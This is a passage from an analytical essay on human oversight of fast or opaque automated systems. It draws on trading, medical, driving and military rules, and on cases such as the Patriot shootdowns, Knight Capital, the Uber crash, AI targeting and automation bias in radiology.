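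Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device and the FDA can regulate it. Human review can therefore keep software outside the rules, much as it can under Article 22 of the GDPR but generally not under the AI Act. The FDA's test also concerns what the software is *intended* to enable, so a doctor accepting every recommendation without reading the reasons doesn't by itself turn the software into a device. Usability tests, which the FDA thinks some developers may need, could show whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, but not how often they do so on a busy ward.

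### Who may refuse treatment?

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based in whole or in part on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

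The law also requires the clinician to consider the recommendation from the patient's own provider, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and her individual circumstances. Suppose a program flags a request for ten more days in a rehabilitation hospital because most patients leave sooner after a hip operation. The insurer's physician can't deny the request for that reason alone. He has to review this patient's case, which may show that she fell again last week.

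Insurers normally have five business days to decide after receiving the information they need, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. They must inform the provider within 24 hours of the decision. If they refuse care, their written notice to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, so a doctor who disagrees can call that person. An inspector can check all of this from the insurer's records.

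The time limits protect patients from delay, but the law sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per clinician. A physician who signed denials in bulk could meet every deadline. He would breach the duty to consider each patient's circumstances, but that breach would be much harder to prove than a late letter.

The law is less clear about whether an insurer may approve requests automatically. Its ban on software decisions covers only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that automatic approvals are allowed. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, and an approval can involve one. That sentence refers back to an older provision on who may deny or modify requests, so the narrower reading, which allows automatic approvals, is more plausible. It also fits the law's purpose, since patients have little reason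 to object to a quick approval.

Inspectors can examine the software as well as the clinicians. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) reminds insurers that they must open these tools to inspection and periodically review their performance, use and outcomes. An audit could at least reveal whether an insurer's physicians agreed with the software in every case.

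### Trading rules stop the machine first

A trading program can send orders much faster than anyone could approve them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires firms to automatically block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and excessive numbers of messages, before they reach the market. Firms must also have a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, switches the system off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

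This last control combines automatic action with an approval gate. For example, the system could make a hundred trades without approval, then stop until a person approves a restart. The firm chooses how many repetitions to allow, so an inspector would have to check both that the throttle works and that the limit is low enough to matter.

People must also monitor trading in real time whenever the firm sends orders. The European Commission assigns this monitoring to the trader in charge of the algorithm and to a risk control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them. Monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for acting as soon as possible.

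The five-second limit therefore applies to the machine's alert, not to the human response. A companion rule for trading venues uses the same limit. According to its explanatory text in EUR-Lex, alerts need to be as close to instantaneous as technically possible, which suggests the figure reflects what alert systems can do more than how quickly people react. A faulty program sending 200 orders a second could send 1,000 before the alert appeared and more while the trader read it, with only the automatic limits to contain the damage during that time.

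Once staff decide to act, they need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every venue. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client produced each order, so it can stop one faulty program without shutting down the others. But cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and a faulty program can make enough trades to threaten the firm's survival, as happened at the US firm Knight Capital in 2012.

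Having a trader authorise orders before submission does not exempt a firm from these rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determined any of an order's parameters, such as its price or timing, even if a human then approved the order. Firms therefore have much less reason to add a token human than they do under the GDPR.

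ESMA also distinguishes between two kinds of limit. A soft block warns the trader, who may override it, preferably through a deliberate step such as re-entering the order. A hard block must hold even if the trader objects, and changing its settings should involve the firm's risk management and compliance staff. ESMA doesn't count a limit as a hard block if the trader can override it without anyone else's involvement.

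Detailed rules have not produced uniform practice. After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls. They found that most firms had built controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The briefing that followed is not binding (ESMA, 2026).

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), relies even less on anyone watching. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and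 its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The same controls apply to orders that people enter by hand. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, allows purely manual checks only if no electronic system is involved before the trade. An order that a broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades in person would qualify. If the broker enters it into an electronic trading system, software has to check the person's order and can block it.

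Brokers must still decide how high to set the limits, and the SEC's staff expect them to be able to justify the figures. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, also points to a requirement to register people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms. These people contribute to oversight mostly before any order exists.

### How the rules fit the labels

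| Rule | Nearest label | What an inspector could measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | None; the driver is a fallback | Time between request and stop; whether displays switch off; whether the car detects an absent driver | Whether the driver understands the traffic when taking over |
| UK user-in-charge | None while the car drives itself | When the car issued a demand and when the transition period ended | Whether the person was in a position to take control |
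| EASA's levels | In the loop at Level 1, mostly on the loop at Level 2, on the loop or in command at Level 3 | Whether the system can act alone and whether a user can intervene | How much oversight a given use needs |
| FDA test | In the loop | Whether the software shows its inputs, sources and validation results; usability tests | Which uses are time-critical |
| SB 1120 | In the loop for denials | The reviewer's licence and name; days taken; records opened | Whether the reviewer considered the patient's case |
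| EU trading standard | On the loop, and in command when setting limits | Alert delay; who was on duty; whether the kill function and throttle work | How fast staff should act and how low the limits should be |
| US market access rule | In command | Whether controls reject test orders; the annual review and certificate | Whether the limits are appropriate |

The trading standard would be difficult to replace with a label such as "on the loop", which describes the trader watching the screen but not the automatic throttle that protects the market even when the trader looks away.

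### Why could these regulators be specific?

Failure is easier to define for a narrow task. A lane keeping system has to stay in its lane and avoid collisions, and a trading order has a price and a size. EASA's levels range from a cockpit display to an aircraft with nobody on board, and they are the least measurable entry in the table. EASA is more likely to set numerical requirements for particular products, once it knows what the system does.

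Past failures also help regulators write specific rules by showing which controls were missing. ESMA's guidance on hard and soft blocks followed from the Nordic crash. But the SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010, two years before Knight Capital's losses, which suggests that regulators can also write precise rules for failures they only expect. They may find it harder to set the right limits without data, which could be one reason the US rule leaves the limits to brokers.

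The interface also affects what a regulator can require. A carmaker controls the dashboard, so UNECE can require it to clear the screen. Exchanges receive orders in standard formats, so software can check every one. Clinical software has to work with incomplete records, different specialties and patients who don't fit the guidelines. The FDA can require an explanation in plain language, but it would struggle to set a single review time for conditions as different as a rash and a stroke.

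SB 1120 doesn't depend much on any of these conditions. Deciding whether treatment is necessary can require open-ended medical judgment. California already licensed clinicians, so it could specify who decides, and it could require insurers to name the clinician responsible. This makes someone accountable for a bad denial but doesn't ensure that the clinician will notice one.

The plumber's bank could copy some of these controls cheaply. It could pause its loan system after an unusual run of refusals until a designated employee restarts it, and print the responsible officer's name and phone number on each letter. An inspector could test both. But a trading limit can stop an order for a million shares because its size alone suggests an error. The plumber's refusal looks like any other, and if he borrows elsewhere, the bank may never learn that he would have repaid. The pause might catch a sudden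 fault that affects hundreds of applicants, but someone would still have to open the plumber's file to find the mistake in it.

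## What is left of oversight when the system acts faster than a person can judge?

An overseer can prevent a harmful action only if she finishes several steps before it is too late. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system then takes some time to respond. The condition is:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + system delay < time budget*

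The overseer's time budget starts when she could first notice the problem and ends when nobody can prevent its effect. A late alert shortens the budget, while distraction or slow brakes increase the time she needs.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 90 km/h towards a broken-down lorry. Its sensors detect the lorry 200 metres away, and it immediately alerts the driver. With firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 52 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within the first 148 metres, which gives him a time budget of 5.9 seconds. If he takes 1 second to look up, 2.5 to understand what is ahead, 0.5 to decide and 0.7 to reach the pedal, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, he needs 5 seconds. He stops about 23 metres short of the lorry.

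If the alert came one second later, he would have only 4.9 seconds and would hit the lorry. He would also hit it at 130 km/h, even with a prompt alert. At that speed the car needs 109 metres to stop, and it covers the other 91 metres in 2.5 seconds.

When the condition is met, a person's judgement could still affect the outcome, though it may be wrong. Intervening can also help when the condition isn't met. Braking too late to avoid a collision still makes it less severe, and stopping a faulty trading program after ten minutes prevents further losses.

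An approval gate stops the system from acting until somebody says yes, but that person has only as long to judge as the decision can wait. A loan application can wait until tomorrow, whereas an air defence crew has to respond before the missile lands.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Army psychologist Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

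The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They launched the missile themselves, so this was a mistaken approval rather than a failure to veto an automatic launch.

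A minute was long enough for the crew to notice a symbol on a screen and press a button, but they had no good way to find out what the symbol represented. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had represented a real missile.

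After this incident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Units kept their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without attacking anything. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or didn't remember that this would let the system fire automatically. The first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

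The missile could have been aborted at any point in its flight, but somebody had to realise in that time that the target was false, and nobody aborted it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to end the attack. Hawley considers this judgement hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had attacked an F-18.

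*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these two incidents made up 18% of the US Patriot units' 11 engagements. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that at least eight of these nine succeeded, and probably all nine. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with some 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles.

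After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for any Patriot attack, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so Patriot could effectively no longer take part in the war. A human approval that takes longer than the missile's flight prevents necessary attacks as well as mistaken ones.

### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital had much more time than the Patriot crews, and its staff watched the problem grow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, before trading began on 1 August 2012, the firm installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. New orders then activated an obsolete function on that server, which sent order after order without counting the shares Knight had already traded.

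At 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error that named the obsolete function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody realised there was a fault to look for in the 89 minutes before the opening.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the obsolete function there too. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost more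 than $460 million.

Knight's staff ran out of time because they tried to understand the fault before stopping the trades. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades even if nobody knew the cause, but the firm had no clear guidance on when to do this. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have reduced the time they needed. Such a rule works when switching off is safe, as it usually is for an order router, but a Patriot crew facing a real missile might die if they switched the system off.

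An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. If these built up at a steady pace, the account passed its limit within about a second.

### Why do people stop watching?

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they do it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

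This adds to the time an overseer needs, because she takes longer to notice a fault, if she notices it at all. More reliable automation can make the problem worse by giving her less to notice. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have little to do also lose track of the situation, so they need longer to understand a problem once they see it. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect them to stay highly vigilant for long periods.

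The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows a more obvious failure to watch. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 72 km/h when Elaine Herzberg began walking across the road with a bicycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | The car's system | The person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
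| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake in an emergency | Is looking down |
| About 1 second | Leaves the response to the operator | Looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Is still tracking Herzberg | Begins to steer left |

The operator had been streaming a television show. An investigator quoted by TTNews said she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg. Investigators thought this was probably enough time for someone watching the road, but the operator looked up only one second before impact.

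The vigilance decrement affects even people who are trying hard to watch. The NTSB instead attributed the operator's prolonged distraction to automation complacency, meaning too little attention to a system that usually works. The two problems need partly different remedies. Shorter shifts might help a tired monitor, but they would do little to stop an operator from looking at a phone. Uber rarely checked the recordings from its operator-facing camera, and it had removed the second person from its test cars. After the crash, it put a second person back in the cars and began checking in real time whether operators were paying attention.

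Uber's design also left any emergency response in the last 1.2 seconds to the operator, although automatic brakes could have started to slow the car sooner. The company had switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, and that system would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer avoid.

### How quickly can drivers take over?

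In takeover experiments, researchers measure how drivers respond when the automation signals them to resume control. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, participants watched videos and answered questions, or read news and sent messages, while the car drove. A warning came five seconds before a critical event, and the researchers timed how long participants took to press a takeover button.

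In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) count the time until the driver's first conscious input, generally when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. They use this stricter measure because pressing a button does not show that a driver has understood the road. It still shows only when the driver began to act, and he might have braked when he should have steered.

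The review cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The average was much shorter, at 1.14 seconds, in data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and tend to respond more slowly when doing other tasks, and results from simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. A carmaker should therefore not treat 2.72 seconds as the time a driver needs.

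Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some take much longer, so a system that allowed exactly the average of 2.72 seconds would also leave a sizeable minority without enough time. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with very little time tend to overreact, so even a quick response may be a poor one.

Giving every driver a very long warning does not solve this either. Drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm, and the review finds that performance gets worse once the warning is unnecessarily long. It proposes that cars predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. This is sensible, but the prediction is hard because takeover time is affected by 23 factors identified in the review, several of which interact.

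Some cars give the driver almost no warning. In some of the road-test scenarios in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars left their lanes an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds after issuing a takeover request. A driver who was already watching might have corrected the steering without the request, but one who relied on it would almost certainly have been too late.

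### Targeting at a chosen pace

When a missile is approaching or a car is about to crash, physics mostly determines how long a person has to respond, but when an army attacks a fixed building, the commanders largely choose the pace and therefore how long people have to review the target.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, that its information systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

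The two accounts conflict over what the program did, but less directly over the time people spent, because the officer described his own practice while the military described what analysts were supposed to do. Twenty seconds may be enough to check that a target is a man, but hardly enough to examine the evidence that he is a fighter. Logs of what analysts opened, and for how long, would help settle the dispute.

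O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. The US used the Maven Smart System, which suggests and prioritises targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time for review. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing covered by Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

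Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed US forces in the region, said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). That may be true, but it leaves open how much time they had. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer because many people can review targets at once. A hundred reviewers on twelve-hour shifts could spend more than an hour on each target, and they could review many of the targets before the war began. Estimating the time available for each review therefore requires the number of reviewers and the hours they worked, as well as the number of strikes.

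On the first day, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics linked the attack to the speed of AI targeting, but the evidence for this is mixed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military had probably chosen the compound in advance, and that people would have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They apparently failed to recognise that new walls and a separate entrance had divided the school from a naval base.

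Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that its systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. As with the Tornado, people had time to act but lacked the right information. Speed could also have contributed. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post, the Inquirer's source, that older targets might not have received updated checks because of the campaign's pace and scale. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so speed's role remains uncertain.

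Commanders have reasons to move quickly. People familiar with the campaign said that Maven helped reduce Iran's ability to strike back, and a mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, though a building will usually still be there the next day. By July, Cooper had reportedly told officials in Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, which suggests that at least some attacks could have waited for another check. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the danger that officers who nominally review every target may come to rely too much on the system. More time would allow careful checks, but officers who rely on the system this way might still not make them.

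### Which requirements still work?

The table applies the main oversight requirements to a system that can cause harm before anyone has time to respond.

| Requirement | What people can still do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group, in the loop | Cannot intervene in every decision | Fails unless the system waits |
| Expert Group, on the loop | Change the design and monitor the system | Met on paper if they only monitor; otherwise depends on advance limits |
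| Expert Group, in command | Decide when and how to use the system | Met through decisions made in advance |
| AI Act, stop function | Prevent later harm, but not the first harm | Can be met on paper |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Select the target before launch | Met, but possibly only on paper |
| Operator-supervised weapon | Cannot end the attack in time | Fails |
| UN Regulation 157 | Take over if they respond in time | Met through the car's ability to stop itself |

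Nobody can intervene in 1,500 trades a second, so the Expert Group's definition of "in the loop" can't be met at that speed. The system could wait for approval of each trade, but it would lose the speed that made it useful. "On the loop" is easier to satisfy. Knight's staff could change their software, and they monitored its trading while it lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Monitoring alone therefore did little good, although they could have used their control over the design to install an automatic limit.

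A person can remain in command of a system however fast it acts, because being in command includes deciding whether to use the system at all. That decision can still be a bad one. Hawley, for example, thinks it was a mistake to use Patriot in automatic mode in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

Whether the AI Act's stop function helps depends on how quickly the harm occurs, as the Knight and Tempe cases illustrate, although Article 14 would not have applied directly to either. A stop button could have prevented most of Knight's losses even if someone had pressed it several minutes late, but pressing one a second before the Tempe crash would not have helped Herzberg. A working button can formally meet the requirement for a stop function, but Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. A provider that relies on a button nobody can press in time should therefore not comply with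 the article as a whole.

The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closest to including the time-budget condition, because it requires that the operator be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. But inspectors have to test the operator as well as the abort command. During the F-18 attack, someone could have aborted the missile, but the launch crew may not have known what it was about to hit. Hawley says people have treated little more than "a warm body" at the controls as enough to meet Patriot's long-standing requirement for "positive human control".

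This matters because the directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, and the exemption covers very fast attacks, when supervision is hardest. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment would not have protected either aircraft, because Patriot's software had classified both as missiles.

A weapon can also meet the definition of semi-autonomous without much human judgement. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so formally they selected the target, but in practice they confirmed the computer's classification with little independent information.

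Regulation 157 deals with the problem more directly than the others, because it requires the car to be able to stop when the driver fails to respond properly. The remaining danger is that the driver may grab the wheel before he understands the traffic, and so take control from a car that could have stopped safely by itself.

### Can advance limits be real control?

Setting a limit in advance can give people more control over a fast system than watching it does. The people who set Knight's $2 million limit could spend hours choosing the figure and ask colleagues for advice. If they had linked the limit to the order router, it would have taken effect within about a second. Baum and Laux count this anticipatory control as oversight if people can revise the limits based on how the system behaves.

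But bad limits also take effect at machine speed. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were set in advance and were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. The Ministry of Defence thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. Uber also decided in advance not to use emergency braking in unavoidable crashes, which left the response to a person who was looking at her phone.

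If an organisation wants to rely on limits instead of live intervention, it should specify at least:

- what the system must measure, such as the value of its trades, the area it may search or the age of its information;
- the figure at which the limit takes effect, with reasons that fit the place and the task;
- how the limit blocks the action, since a figure on a screen is not enough;
- what the system does next, and what happens if stopping is itself dangerous;
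- when staff must disconnect the system without waiting for a diagnosis, and who may restart it; and
- who reviews the limit, how often, and which events require an immediate review.

The choice of what to limit matters most. A limit on the age of target information might have protected the school in Minab, because the school had been separate from the naval base for about a decade, while a cap on daily strikes would not necessarily have done so. The system could have blocked any strike on a site until someone had compared the original file with recent images. A person would still have to make the comparison properly, but the block would guarantee that the question of whether the file was still accurate came up before the attack.

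Limits can also apply after something goes wrong. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. These measures would come too late for the first victims but could prevent the same error from killing others. A commander might reasonably object that a complete pause would help the enemy, so the rule could suspend only attacks that rely on the same data or procedure. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, nobody would know that the limit needed changing.

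Operators also need to know what a limit does and which actions remove it. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown was a sensible precaution, and it stopped the system from firing until the tactical director gave an order that he thought would only prepare the launchers. An on-screen warning that the next step would allow automatic fire, followed by a separate confirmation, might have saved the F-18.

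## What is left of oversight when the reviewer cannot see why the system decided?

An overseer can have plenty of time to examine an output and still have no way to find out why the system produced it. This opacity has three common causes, which call for different remedies:

- **Nobody can read the system's workings.** A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, calculates its output from millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Even its developers may be unable to trace one refused loan to a reason.
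- **The owner keeps the workings secret.** A lender that buys a credit score may never learn how the seller calculated it, as in the SCHUFA case. Armed forces classify the details of their weapons.
- **The overseer has no independent evidence.** The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little with which to check the computer's classification.

Suppose the plumber's bank replaces its neural network with a short, public formula. The officer can now see how his income figure leads to a refusal, but if she has only the formula and its inputs, she can't tell whether the figure is wrong. An officer with three years of the plumber's accounts could spot that mistake even if nobody understood the system. Independent evidence is therefore usually more useful for catching an error in a single case than knowing how the system works. Someone who wants to find out whether the system treats self-employed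 people unfairly in general has to study the system itself or its results for many applicants, and secrecy can prevent both.

### Do experts notice wrong advice?

Radiologists always have some independent evidence, because they can look at the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

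| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI. The comparison is also between different mammograms, so it does not show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread without any suggestion.

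In a British experiment reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI as a baseline and again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases when they used AI.

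The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases it marked something suspicious where there was no cancer, and the readers correctly cleared more of these with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). One likely reason is that a mark shows the reader which spot to examine and dismiss. If the AI marks nothing, she has to search the whole image again to check its result. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since the readers all used the AI in the second round.

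People with less experience reading scans can find an AI's false marks harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

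Researchers put far more errors into these tests than a hospital would normally see. AI can also make radiologists more accurate overall, as RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports. But if a reviewer's accuracy improves mainly because the system is usually right, she may still be poor at catching its mistakes, which is the job an oversight rule gives her.

### Do explanations help?

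Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, have produced some of the best results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own judgement, they followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

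That is a large improvement, but the heatmaps may have had an unusual advantage. The researchers altered the recommendations by hand, so a heatmap based on the AI's original analysis could have contradicted the altered advice. When a real system misreads an image, its heatmap may highlight the wrong place too. The readers had also seen the cases before, though at least a month earlier.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how written explanations affected the accuracy of 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one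 diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, 25–31% when they saw little more than a single diagnosis, and 63–80% when they saw a ranked list. Showing the reasoning was therefore much safer than showing a list, but no better than showing a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

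Other explanations have mainly increased trust. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI outputs. People relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. In another experiment, which its researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

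### What if the bias is on the screen?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would resist a system whose bias they could see. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans.

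The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Even so, participants were as likely to follow it as to follow the fair AI. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

The AI influenced participants' choices but did not determine them. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Participants' own preferences continued to affect their choices as well.

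The participants' incentives offer one explanation. The experimenters paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% versus 85%), so participants could earn more by following discriminatory advice. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. If the plumber's bank wants its officers to reject discriminatory refusals, it has to tell them so and avoid rewarding them only for loans that are repaid, because a clearer explanation on the screen will not change their instructions or incentives.

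### Can the reviewer check the answer?

Several of these results make more sense if explanations are useful mainly because they help people check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues this and distinguishes verifiability from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the system reached its output. Faithful explanations may teach people over time what a system is good at, but the paper argues that for a single decision, it matters more whether the person can verify the answer.

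If the bank's system gives "no income in March" as its reason, the officer can check the plumber's March statement. An explanation that income variability lowered his score by 12 points may describe the calculation accurately, but it doesn't help her decide whether he is likely to repay.

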